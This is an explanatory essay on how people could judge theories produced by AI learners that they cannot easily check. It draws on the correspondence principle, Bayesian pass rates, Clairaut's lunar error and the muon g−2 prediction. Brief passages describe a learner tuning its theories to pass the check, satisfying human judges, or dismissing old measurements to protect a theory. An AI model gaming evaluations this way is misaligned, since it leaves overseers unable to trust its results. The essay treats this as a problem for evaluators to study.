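# Telling a correct but unfamiliar theory from a wrong one when humans cannot check it

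## The question and the terms it needs

Physicists judge a new theory by comparing its predictions with measurements and with the predictions of the theory it would replace. General relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, gives almost exactly Newton's results for thrown stones and for most motions in the solar system. The two theories differ more where gravity is strong or speeds are high, and very precise instruments can detect small differences elsewhere. A successor to general relativity would have to match its results wherever astronomers have checked them. These comparisons assume that people can read the new theory and calculate with it. A machine that forms theories from data might propose one that people can neither read nor use for calculations, and it is unclear how anyone could then tell whether it is right.

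An early version of the problem came up in an online argument about a short story published in May 2008. Its author concluded that a superintelligent reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. A commenter proposed testing this by showing a learning program three frames of a falling ball, or a picture of a bent blade of grass, to see whether it produced anything like general relativity. If it did, the commenter would stop building such programs until someone had worked out how to make them safe.

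Other readers objected that general relativity might be wrong, and that the program might leave it out because it has found the mistake. One reader thought this likely, since general relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together as they stand. The test would then mark the best possible answer as a failure, and the tester would mistake a very capable system for a weak one. Another commenter replied that the program would presumably produce a theory that is right where general relativity is wrong, and that people should be able to recognise this because the new theory would still agree with general relativity everywhere anyone has tested it. The same commenter added that the output might be so hard to understand that nobody could tell what it predicts, in which case the tester would learn nothing.

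A *learner* is any system that forms a theory or a predictor from data, such as a neural network, a language model or an AI agent (a language model that runs programs and takes actions on its own). The *old theory* is the accepted one that a new theory would replace or extend. Its *tested region* is the range of conditions in which people have compared it with measurement and found it accurate. The commenter's repair is a *correspondence check*, which tests whether the new theory gives the old theory's results throughout the tested region. The reasoning is that the old theory agrees with measurement there, so a correct new theory must too. A check can err by *false rejection*, when people judge a correct theory wrong, or by *false acceptance*, when a wrong theory passes. The original webcam test would have falsely rejected any program that had improved on Einstein.

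### Unreadable, incomputable, unmeasurable

"Too hard to understand" runs together several difficulties that call for different remedies.

The theory may be unreadable. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a theory as a predictive description of links between things, and requires it to contain at least one statement that relates measurable quantities. By that standard, x = y·z is not yet a scientific theory, because nobody can test it until someone ties the letters to something in the world, for instance x to the number of trees per acre of forest. A learner could write pages of mathematically correct equations whose symbols nobody can connect to any instrument reading. That would be an *opaque theory*, one that people cannot read well enough to say what it predicts, so they could not begin the correspondence check.

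An opaque learner is different from an opaque theory. Kaiser and colleagues remark that scientists do not submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers, and a machine's inner workings matter just as little if it produces a theory that others can read. Their example of a machine that produces no such theory is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins with great accuracy but does not explain how they fold. People can compare such a predictor's output with measurements case by case inside the tested region, but they cannot tell from inspecting it where it will stop working.

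A theory may also be readable and still not yield the number that a test needs. An *intractable prediction* is one that the theory determines but that nobody can compute with the time and machines available. Quantum mechanics has many. Its basic equation fits on one line, but no computer can solve it exactly for an ordinary lump of material. Such a theory can still be intelligible under the definition that Kaiser and colleagues adopt from the philosophy of science, which requires only that scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Its readers can look for special cases that are easy to compute and check those, which gives them an advantage over readers of an opaque theory.

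Finally, people may be able to read the theory and work out its predictions, but find that these differ from the old theory's only where nobody can measure. General relativity implied gravitational waves long before any instrument could detect one. Kaiser and colleagues use this case to show how a new technology can make an untestable statement testable. Titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, gives a more everyday example in a 2023 reply to the short story. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some ten billion times as much. No amount of webcam footage will reveal the attraction. Henry Cavendish did measure the pull between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance (a hanging rod that twists under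 minute forces) and a cage to keep out the wind.

When people cannot observe the conditions where the new theory differs from the old one, like this, the new theory passes the correspondence check. So does every rival that differs from the old theory only under conditions people cannot observe. People need a *regime-shift test* to tell these theories apart, which tests a claim under conditions outside those from which the learner drew it. The instrument for that test may not exist yet.

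### Why a strange design is easier to judge than a strange theory

Physicists have already accepted machine output that struck them as absurd. Quanta Magazine's 2025 article *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes the work of Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had earlier led the team optimising the LIGO detectors. These two instruments have arms four kilometres long and register a gravitational wave as a change in arm length smaller than the width of a proton. Adhikari's team gave a design program the parts of such an instrument and let it combine them freely. The first results had no symmetry and made no sense to anyone. Even after the team tidied them up, Adhikari said he would still have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

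It was still clearly effective, but finding out why took months. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates on its way from the main instrument to the detector. The ring probably uses a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the idea.

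The team could tell that the layout worked before they understood how, because it contained no new physics. They could use known optics to calculate the sensitivity of any arrangement of lasers and mirrors, even an inelegant one.

The same article describes a second case with the same structure. The physicist Mario Krenn, whose software Adhikari's team had adapted, was looking for ways to entangle two particles that have never met, that is, to put them into a single shared quantum state. His program computes the difference between the state an experiment would produce and the state he wants, then adjusts the experiment until the difference reaches zero. When his student Soren Arlt showed him the result, Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis found it was right, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built the experiment, which worked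 as intended. The search and the analysis both scored the design using quantum mechanics, which nobody involved had any reason to doubt.

Existing rules can't be used to score a new theory when the theory proposes to change those rules. If physicists judged a successor to general relativity by general relativity's own equations, every improvement would count as an error. They can still use measurements, and they can use the old theory as a summary of past measurements, which is how the correspondence check uses it.

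Some machine output falls between a design and a theory. Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his collaborators trained a model to estimate the density of clumps of dark matter (the unseen mass that helps to hold galaxies together) from the properties of neighbouring clumps. According to Quanta Magazine, the resulting formula fitted the data better than one that people had devised, but Cranmer complained that it came without an explanation of how one would arrive at it. Researchers can test such a formula directly over the range that the data cover. Without a derivation, they have little basis for trusting it outside that range.

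### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how much passing the correspondence check should raise confidence in a theory. Suppose a learner has produced 1,000 candidate theories, exactly one of which is correct. Suppose the correct theory always passes the check and 2% of the wrong ones also pass. About 20 of the 999 wrong theories then pass along with the correct one. Passing therefore raises the probability that a given theory is correct from 0.1% to 1 / (1 + 999 × 0.02), or about 4.8%.

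More generally, if p is the probability that a candidate is correct before the check, and f is the fraction of wrong candidates that pass, then

P(correct, given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

In this example, passing the check raises the probability that a theory is correct from 0.1% to 4.8%. Although the check catches 98% of wrong theories, a theory that passes is still wrong about nineteen times in twenty, because wrong theories greatly outnumber correct ones and a machine can easily generate more of them.

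Selection makes passing the check much weaker evidence that a theory is correct. Suppose the learner discards its failures before anyone sees them, or keeps adjusting each candidate until it matches the old results, so that half of the wrong candidates now pass. About 500 wrong theories then survive beside the correct one, and the probability that any given survivor is correct drops to about 0.2%. The comparison and the data are the same as before, but a pass now only doubles the initial probability instead of multiplying it nearly fiftyfold. Krenn's program also reduced a discrepancy to zero, but this did no harm because the discrepancy measured what he wanted. A learner that tunes its theories to agree with the old one minimises disagreement inside the tested region, while people want to know about cases outside it. Learners trained to satisfy human judges can have the same problem.

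A second test helps most if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it also lets through 2% of wrong theories and its errors are independent, then on average only 0.4 wrong theories in the unselected pool pass both tests, and a theory that passes both has about a 71% chance of being correct. Such independence is hard to get. A second test inside the same tested region may let through the same 20 wrong theories, which would leave the chance at 4.8%. This is the argument for regime-shift tests, because a wrong theory that fits the old conditions has not been fitted to the new ones.

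The example also optimistically assumed that the correct theory always passes. People misread unfamiliar theories and make mistakes in unfamiliar calculations. If they wrongly reject the correct candidate 30% of the time, the probability that a passing candidate is correct falls only from 4.8% to 3.4%. The more serious problem is that in three out of ten such searches, they discard the one right answer and go on to choose among wrong ones.

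The check cannot distinguish between theories that make identical predictions throughout the tested region. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds between two theories by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other. If the two theories make identical predictions, this ratio is 1. Odds of ten to one before the measurements therefore remain ten to one afterwards, however many measurements of the same kind are made.

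The webcam is such a case, as titotal argues. Three frames of a falling apple cannot distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's. They also fit a camera on board an accelerating spaceship, or ground that exerts a constant force on everything above it. Choosing the simplest theory does not help, because Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture, and so would rank below rivals that need no such body. The two pictures that titotal used, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer-generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity, so there was no right answer to find in them. The short story made only the weaker claim that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, but listing a theory is much less than having grounds to prefer it.

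### Two current views

Some physicists expect ordinary scientific practice to be enough for checking AI results. In Malone's *AI's black box problem*, a 2026 feature in *Physics World*, Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel, sees no fundamental reason why fully autonomous scientific systems could not eventually exist. He argues that people could check these systems' results by repeating the calculations and testing the predictions. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, considers reproducibility more important than interpretability.

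This is surely right in many cases, and the history of LIGO's strange ring supports it. But Greljo's answer works only when people can repeat the calculation and an instrument can test the prediction, so it doesn't cover intractable predictions or differences that nobody can measure. Sutherland was talking about machine-learning models in research, where the concern is whether people can trust a model's outputs. Reproducibility alone is too weak a standard for theories, because the 20 wrong survivors in the example above could all be reproducible.

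Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, is less confident. A philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, he writes that future AI systems may produce hypotheses and theoretical frameworks that people find increasingly hard to evaluate or even comprehend, and that such work could look like a hallucination while containing real insight. He presents this only as a possibility, and holds that AI systems have so far made no discovery that changed the basic outlook of a science. His historical precedent is Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance went unappreciated at first. The precedent fits his purpose poorly because Mendel's laws are short and people can test them by counting peas. It illustrates false rejection of a theory that people could read, compute and measure.

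## Why a correct theory should agree with the old one where it was tested

The correspondence check takes its name from a principle that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr named in 1920, but his principle had a different purpose. In his theory of the atom, an electron could occupy only certain orbits, numbered outwards from 1, and the atom emitted light when the electron jumped between them. Classical physics, which preceded quantum theory, instead predicted that an orbiting electron that repeated its path ω times a second would emit light at the frequencies ω, 2ω, 3ω and so on, the harmonics of its motion. Bohr found that a jump of one orbit corresponds to the first harmonic, a jump of two orbits to the second, and so on. In hydrogen, the match is poor for small orbits and close for large ones. The light from a jump between orbits 2 and 1 has three times the frequency at which the electron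 circles in orbit 2. For a jump between orbits 100 and 99, the light's frequency differs from the electron's orbital frequency by only about 1.5%.

Physicists often attribute to Bohr a general requirement that quantum theory reproduce classical results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, scholars of his work agree that this is not what he meant by the principle, though they disagree about what he did mean. On one reading, he meant a rule about which jumps an electron can make between orbits. If the classical motion has no second harmonic, for example, the electron cannot jump two orbits at once. That rule also holds for small orbits, where classical physics fails. Bohr was using the old theory to help build the new one, whereas we use the correspondence check to judge a theory that already exists.

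Heinz Post, a philosopher of science at Chelsea College in London, proposed the general version of this principle in 1971. According to Hartmann's *On correspondence* (2002), Post held that an acceptable new theory must explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor by turning into that predecessor under the conditions where tests have confirmed it. Post believed that physics and chemistry had followed this pattern for 300 years. One of his favourite examples was the periodic table, whose ordering of the elements survived when quantum mechanics gave a new account of atoms. He also thought that theories that broke the principle should be discarded.

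### The argument, and one formula

A correct new theory should agree with the old one where the old one was tested, because both match the same measurements. If both match every measurement to within 1%, their predictions can differ by no more than about 2% at any measured point, however different the theories look on paper. This assumes that the measurements are sound and that people have worked out both sets of predictions correctly. The theories may still differ by amounts too small for the instruments to detect.

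Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving, shows the pattern. Newton's formula for a body of mass m and speed v is ½mv². In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of motion at high speeds, the formula is

T = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. The two look unrelated until one expands the square root in powers of v²/c². The expansion of 1/√(1 − x) begins 1 + x/2 + 3x²/8 + 5x³/16. Putting v²/c² for x, subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives

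T = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …)

When Einstein's formula for kinetic energy is written as a series, Newton's formula is the first term and the rest is a correction. A car at 30 metres per second moves at about one ten-millionth of the speed of light, and the first correction adds 7.5 parts in a million billion. If the car weighs a tonne, its kinetic energy is 450,000 joules and the correction is about three billionths of a joule. Einstein's value doesn't exceed Newton's by 1% until about 34,000 kilometres per second. At half the speed of light the excess is 23.8%, of which the first correction contributes 18.75 percentage points.

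The same formula shows that agreement at low speeds fixes the already known first term but barely constrains the correction, which is the new part of the theory. Suppose a learner proposed a coefficient of 40 instead of ¾. An instrument that measured the car's energy to one part in a million could not rule this out, or any other coefficient below about 100 million.

Even here, not every equation of the new theory becomes an equation of the old one. Hartmann gives an example from the philosopher Hans Radder. In special relativity, a body at rest has an energy of mc², which stays the same however slowly things move and has no counterpart in Newton's mechanics. The check still works because experiments in mechanics measure changes in energy, and a constant cancels out of those.

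### Can it be a theorem?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has asked whether the argument can be made into a theorem. He started from the maxim "it all adds up to normality", which he calls Egan's law after the novelist Greg Egan. It means that new models must reproduce the old ones wherever the old ones worked. An "Egan's theorem" would ideally also describe the new model's internal structure, such as which of its quantities are independent of each other, or where to find the old model within it.

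He has proved a version for one class of models. Suppose a company knows only that it sells on average 40 green, 20 red and 10 blue widgets a day. Many probability distributions fit those averages. The principle of maximum entropy picks the most uncertain of them, which contains no information beyond the averages. Learning a new fact means adding another average that the distribution must fit.

An invented example illustrates the theorem's claim. A shop sells some red widgets on 80% of days and some green ones on 90%. The old model includes only the fact about red, so maximum entropy sets its probability for green at 50%. The new model includes only the fact about green, so its probability for red is 50%. We can score each model by the average number of bits (binary digits) needed to record a day's outcome with it, where fewer is better. The old model scores 1.72 and the new one 1.47, so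 the new model is better overall even though it is wrong about red, which the old model had right. A model that includes both facts scores 1.19.

The proof shows that this always happens. A maximum-entropy model has the form

P(x) = exp(λ · (f(x) − μ)) / Z

Here f(x) lists the features the model uses, μ lists their known averages, λ holds one weight for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The correct weights minimize Z. Wentworth assumes that the averages in μ are exactly right, so the exponent averages to zero over the real data and the model's average log-probability is −ln Z. A smaller Z therefore means better predictions.

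A combined model uses the features of both the old model and the new one. Fitting it means finding the smallest Z over both sets of weights. Fitting the new model is the same search with the old weights held at zero. Searching a wider range cannot give a larger minimum, so the combined model predicts at least as well as the new one. If the two do equally well and the best weights are unique, they are the same model, so the new model already gave the old averages. The new model therefore either reproduces what the old one got right or can be improved by adding the old facts.

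Wentworth says the underlying idea seems close to trivial, and the theorem was not the one he wanted. It assumes perfect knowledge of the averages, which would take unlimited data, and its features are an imperfect stand-in for causal structure (what affects what). He still sees some substance in it, because the proof constructs the better model explicitly and a long enough list of features can express facts such as the independence of two variables.

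A third limitation, which matters more for judging a learner, is that two models can make identical predictions now and still respond differently to new data. Values drawn from a standard bell curve have an average fourth power of 3 and an average sixth power of 15. If one model includes the first number as an explicit fact and another doesn't, their predictions are the same, since the curve already has that value. But if new data show that the average sixth power is 12, the first model must keep its average fourth power at 3 as it adjusts, while the second can change it.

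### When the old theory is not a simple limit

Post knew of one clear exception to his principle, quantum mechanics. He held that it does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics, and he blamed this on quantum mechanics being incomplete. Hartmann finds it ironic that the exception is the best theory physicists have. Under a strict reading of Post's principle, physicists would have to reject quantum mechanics, which would be a serious false rejection.

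A result that the physicist Paul Ehrenfest proved in 1927 illustrates the difficulty. Quantum mechanics gives a particle a spread of possible positions. Ehrenfest showed that its average momentum changes at a rate equal to the average force. Under Newton's law, that rate would equal the force at the average position, which can be different. Suppose the force equals the cube of the distance from some point, and the particle is equally likely to be at distance 1 or 3. The average distance is 2, where the force is 8, but the average force is (1 + 27)/2 = 14. The two forces agree when the spread is small compared with the distances over which the force changes, as it is for a thrown stone.

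Mathematicians have therefore worked on a more careful comparison, which Simon Saunders describes in *To What Physics Corresponds* (1993). They choose a set of classical motions, a length of time and an acceptable error. They then try to prove that for each motion some quantum state exists whose average position and momentum stay within that error for the whole time. Saunders reports considerable progress. This is the right form for a correspondence check because it specifies where the two theories should agree and how closely. He grants that it leaves the measurement problem open. Classical mechanics gives one definite outcome, while quantum mechanics gives probabilities, and physicists disagree about how a single result comes about. But the check compares predicted readings with actual ones, which physicists can do using the standard rule for probabilities without agreeing on what the rule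 means.

Some limits fail more sharply. *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Robert Batterman's former entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this with two quadratic equations that contain a small number ε. The equation x² + x − 9ε = 0 has two solutions, which move smoothly to 0 and −1 as ε shrinks to zero, so the limit is *regular*. The equation εx² + x − 9 = 0 also has two solutions for any small positive ε, but only one, x = 9, when ε is exactly zero. For ε = 0.01 the solutions are about 8.3 and −108, and for ε = 0.001 they are about 8.9 and −1,009. As ε shrinks to zero, one solution approaches 9 and the other goes to negative infinity, so the limit is *singular*.

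In *Theories between theories*, Batterman (1995) classifies the passage from special relativity to Newton as regular, meaning the new theory approaches the old one smoothly, and the passages from quantum to classical mechanics and from light waves to light rays as singular. He argues that in the singular cases separate theories describe the border regions. In a rainbow, for example, treating light as rays gives infinite brightness at the edge of the bow, and no refinement of the wave theory will approach that smoothly. But nobody has measured infinite brightness, so the ray theory's tested region does not include the edge, and a correct successor has no reason to agree with it there. Singular cases therefore rule out a check that requires the old equations to emerge everywhere as some number goes to zero, but not a check restricted to measured conditions.

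There is also a dispute about whether a singular limit stops the deeper theory from explaining the shallower one. Andrew Wayne (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, argues that it need not, giving the example of an oscillator whose large-scale behaviour can be fully explained in lower-level terms despite such a limit.

### What successors leave out

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that the theory that wins a scientific revolution may solve more problems overall and yet fail to explain something its predecessor did. Philosophers call these failures Kuhn-losses. For example, Descartes held in the seventeenth century that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction. Newton's laws, which replaced this theory, would let a planet travel either way.

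This is a fair objection to the check as people usually state it. Newton's theory did not predict, as Descartes's did, that the planets all orbit in the same direction, and a strict examiner would have marked it down. But it did not contradict the observations, because it left the direction to depend on how the solar system began. The argument from measurements shows only that a correct theory cannot contradict what people have measured, not that it must predict all of it. An examiner should therefore record a missing prediction separately from a wrong one, or the check will reject correct theories for having a narrower subject.

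Saunders accepts that one can always find some theorem or explanation in an old theory that has no exact counterpart in its successor. He denies that such losses affect the core of mechanics, and he reviews the cases that the philosopher Larry Laudan had listed against continuity. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre but kept the ancient method of building planetary motion from circles that move on other circles. In modern notation, that method is a sum of rotating terms, an early form of the Fourier analysis that physicists still use. He dropped the equant, a device Ptolemy used to make the speed along a circle uneven. Physicists later abandoned the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They had never found a working mechanical model of it, so they lost no successful explanation, and they still use the mathematics of continuous media for light inside materials.

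His best example is relativity. A small change to Einstein's reasoning gives rules for comparing moving observers that leave one number open, a speed that is the same for everybody. The rules are those of Newtonian physics if that speed is infinite and Einstein's if it is finite. Heisenberg worked in a similar way in 1925, keeping the classical equations of motion but changing the rule for multiplying the quantities in them.

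Kuhn and Laudan both allowed that mechanics is unusually continuous, but treated it as a special case. Saunders replies that mechanics came before almost every other mature science, so scientists in later fields could use its already stable concepts. He argues that an exception this large would require a new account of the rest of science. One objection is that he has simply picked out the part of science that never changed. He answers that this part is coherent, because there have been only mechanics, electromagnetism, relativity and quantum theory since Newton. Hartmann is not fully persuaded, and finds it somewhat too convenient to call the troublesome parts of a theory insignificant and count only the mathematics that survived.

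The continuity looks real, but it has two possible causes. Correct theories may have to share mathematical structure with their predecessors, or physicists may keep the old structure because they trained on it and starting again takes a lot of work. Hartmann thinks the second explanation may be partly true. The difference hardly matters for a human theory, but only the first cause could apply to a learner that did not train on physics textbooks. The history of mechanics is therefore weak evidence about the mathematical structure of such a learner's theories.

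### Agreement in predictions, and translation between concepts

The last objection, which Paul Feyerabend made in 1962, is that "mass", "length" and "time" mean different things in Newton's physics and in Einstein's, so neither theory's statements follow from the other's. The philosopher Hartry Field made the objection more precise in 1973. Relativity has two quantities that might be Newton's mass: the rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and the total mass, which grows with speed. Field found no good way to decide which one Newton had been talking about.

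For the car at 30 metres per second, the two masses differ by five parts in a million billion. A physicist can use either one in the calculation, and no instrument will detect the difference. At half the speed of light they differ by 15%, and the choice matters. The two theories' predictions therefore agree throughout the range where Newton's theory was tested, even though mass, his central concept, has no single counterpart in Einstein's theory.

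Shaffer (2008) argues in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle* that conceptual change leaves Post's followers with a dilemma. If they require new theories to keep the old concepts, they require something science often rightly gives up. If they require only the old equations and constants, they keep symbols that refer to nothing, which no experiment can confirm. He concludes that nobody has yet justified the principle as a rule for how science should proceed. This is a strong argument against conserving old theories for their own sake. But the correspondence check needs people to agree on what they did in the laboratory and where the pointer stopped, not to conserve the old theory. Followers of Newton and Einstein can agree on those facts.

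They may still disagree about what the pointer was measuring. Post admitted that the successful part of an old theory can look smaller once a new theory replaces it. A learner could therefore answer a failed check by claiming that the old measurements were mistaken, and sometimes it would be right. People should then ask for a separate test of the instrument, since otherwise the learner could protect any theory from the check by shrinking the region that counts as tested.

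Philosophers have built both kinds of agreement into their accounts of how one theory absorbs another, which Palacios compares in *Intertheory Relations in Physics*. In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim required the new theory to explain every observation that the old one explained, but they required no link between the two theories' internal structures. Ernest Nagel required more, namely that one can derive the old laws from the new ones with the help of *bridge laws*, which connect the two vocabularies. For example, one bridge law between heat and atoms is that the temperature of a thin gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Palacios notes that the weaker relation cannot explain why the old theory succeeded, so people cannot use it to determine when the old theory is still safe to use.

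The argument from measurements supports agreement of Kemeny and Oppenheim's kind, but it does not guarantee a short translation between the new theory and the old one. Some translation always exists when people can run the new theory, because they can compute the instrument readings it predicts and describe them in the old vocabulary. But that translation may be as long as the whole calculation, and it may not show which part of the new theory plays the role of mass or temperature. Wentworth had this worry in mind when he imagined that the company's better model might use a "weird ontology", in which the things the company cares about are hard to express. His theorem ensures that the best model contains the old averages, but it does not limit how much work people may need to do to extract them.

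## The Moon and the muon: when the calculation, not the theory, was in doubt

A correspondence check compares predictions, which someone must first calculate. If a prediction disagrees with measurement, either the theory or the calculation is wrong. Physicists nearly blamed an accepted theory for a flaw in their own calculation in the 1740s, when studying the Moon, and, it now seems, again in 2021, when studying a particle called the muon.

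### Half the Moon's motion

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse. The point farthest from the Earth, the apogee, moves round the Earth by about 3.0 degrees a month and completes a circuit in roughly nine years. If only the Earth pulled on the Moon, Newton's inverse-square law would keep the apogee fixed. The Sun's pull makes it move, but Newton could account for only half of this motion, according to Physics Today's *The 18th century battle over lunar motion*.

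By 1740 mathematicians could write the problem as four differential equations but could solve them only approximately. Alexis Clairaut and Jean d'Alembert in Paris and Leonhard Euler in Berlin all found half the observed motion of the apogee, according to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. IMCCE's *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022), from the Paris institute for celestial mechanics, gives the calculated advance as 1 degree, 31 minutes and 28 seconds per revolution, which would carry the apogee once around the Earth in 18 years. On 15 November 1747 Clairaut, encouraged by Euler's support, told the Paris Academy that the inverse-square law was false. BookOfProofs' *Clairaut, Alexis Claude* adds that d'Alembert had just deposited a paper there whose calculations agreed with Clairaut's.

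A series that astronomers worked out later shows what had gone wrong. Let m be the length of the month (27.3 days) divided by the length of the year, which is 0.0748. Leaving aside smaller effects such as the tilt of the Moon's orbit, the fraction of a full turn that the apogee advances each month is

3m²/4 + 225m³/32 + …

The first term is 0.0042 of a turn, or 1.5 degrees. The second adds 1.1 degrees, which brings the total to 2.6. The third, 4071m⁴/128, adds nearly 0.4 and brings it to 2.9, close to the observed 3.0.

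The second term adds 70% to the first. It was natural to expect only 7 or 8%, because each power of m is about thirteen times smaller than the one before, but the second term's coefficient is more than nine times as large as the first's. Nobody could have seen this from the first term alone. Clairaut had worked out the Sun's pull as though the Moon followed a slowly turning ellipse. But the Sun also distorts the ellipse, which changes the Sun's pull on the Moon, and he had assumed this change was negligible.

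His remedy was to add an inverse-fourth-power term to the law of gravity. The naturalist Buffon objected that a law of nature should have only one term. The quarrel was known abroad by 1751, when *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke* described it as a "warm dispute".

Buffon could have made a stronger objection by checking Clairaut's law where Newton's had already been tested. To supply the missing 1.5 degrees, the new term would have to be about 0.4% of the ordinary pull at the Moon's distance. A stone at the Earth's surface is 60 times closer to the Earth's centre, so the new term there would be 60² = 3,600 times larger relative to the ordinary pull, or about fifteen times that pull. Stones would then accelerate about sixteen times faster than they do. Clairaut's law in this simple form would therefore have failed the correspondence check, although a more elaborate extra term might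 have passed.

By the spring of 1748 Clairaut had realised that the gap came from his approximations. On 17 May 1749 he told the Academy that his theory now agreed with the inverse-square law. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell wrote that Clairaut discovered this only while working out the consequences of the modified law he had suggested. Astronomers later found a similar gap in Mercury's orbit that did require a change to the law.

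### Three calculators and one approximation

Clairaut had good reason for his announcement. Three of the best mathematicians in Europe had reached the same figure, and people normally treat such agreement as strong evidence that a calculation is right. But all three had shortened the calculation in much the same way, so their results were not independent checks.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether the calculations could share a flaw. Suppose that before the calculations the odds were 100 to 1 in favour of Newton's law, that a false law would certainly produce the gap, and that any one calculation has a 10% chance of a flaw that produces it. If the flaws were independent, all three calculations would go wrong together one time in 1,000. The odds would then shift to 10 to 1 against the law, and Clairaut would be right to abandon it. If all three calculations depended on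 the same approximation, they would go wrong together one time in ten. The odds would still be 10 to 1 in favour of the law, and the sensible next step would be to recheck the approximation.

The same applies to a learner whose theory fails a test. If the three programs used to calculate the theory's predictions all make the same simplification, their agreement hardly counts against the theory. Such a false rejection is easy to miss because everyone who repeats the calculation with that simplification gets the same answer.

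### What goes into the muon prediction

The muon is a short-lived particle similar to the electron but about 207 times as heavy. It acts as a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists express as a number g. The simplest relativistic quantum theory predicts that g is exactly 2. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of all forces except gravity, other particles briefly appear and vanish around the muon, which shifts g slightly. Physicists predict and measure the shift as a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592. From here on, a and its parts are given in units of 10⁻¹¹ (one hundred-billionth), which makes a about 116,592,000.

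To measure a, physicists at Fermilab sent muons around a large magnetic ring. In the ring, a muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. The difference between the two rates is proportional to a, and would be zero if g were exactly 2. The team could follow the axis because muons decay into positrons (the electron's antiparticles), and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off along the axis.

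Most of the predicted value comes from electromagnetism. This part is a series like the one for the Moon, but in powers of 0.00232 instead of m. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, give the first five coefficients as roughly 0.5, 0.77, 24, 131 and 750. These coefficients grow as worryingly as any in the lunar series, but 0.00232 is about thirty times smaller than m. The terms therefore shrink quickly, from roughly 116,141,000 to 413,000, 30,000, 381 and 5. The electromagnetic total is uncertain by only 0.2. The heavy W, Z and Higgs particles contribute another 154.4, with an uncertainty of 0.4.

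The effects of quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons and similar particles, are much harder to calculate. A photon near the muon can turn briefly into a quark and an antiquark, an effect called *hadronic vacuum polarisation*. At the low energies that matter most, the force between quarks is so strong that physicists cannot calculate this effect as a series of shrinking terms. It contributes only about 7,000 of the 116,592,000, but it causes most of the uncertainty in the prediction.

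One way to find this contribution is to measure the effect elsewhere. When an electron and a positron collide, they can annihilate into a photon that turns into quarks, so the collisions reveal how readily photons do this. Experimenters count how often collisions at each energy produce hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. A formula then combines the counts:

a(hadronic) = (αM/3π)² × ∫ K(s) R(s) / s² ds

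Here α is the strength of electromagnetism, M is the muon's mass, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the rate of hadron production relative to a standard theoretical rate, and K(s) is a known function that varies slowly. Dividing by s² gives most of the weight to low energies, where the collisions mainly produce pairs of pions, the lightest hadrons.

The other way starts from the equations for quarks and gluons. In *lattice* calculations, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and solve the equations on a supercomputer. They repeat this with finer grids and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. For example, *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) used six spacings between 0.039 and 0.097 femtometres. A proton is about 1.7 femtometres across.

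### How the prediction moved

In 2020 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, which theorists and experimenters formed to agree on one prediction, took the hadronic term from collision data because it judged that lattice calculations were not yet reliable at the precision it needed. The resulting prediction for a, published in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020), was 116,591,810.

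Fermilab's first result followed in April 2021, when *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* reported a value 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction and in excellent agreement with an earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Combining the two experiments raised the gap to 4.2 standard deviations. If the stated uncertainties were right, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 40,000 tries. Many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible.

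| | Predicted | Measured | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 251 ± 59 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 38 ± 63 | 0.6 |

In the same week, the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group published a lattice calculation with a larger hadronic term, which brought the prediction much closer to the measurement. It was a single result against decades of collision data, and the Theory Initiative did not change its prediction straight away.

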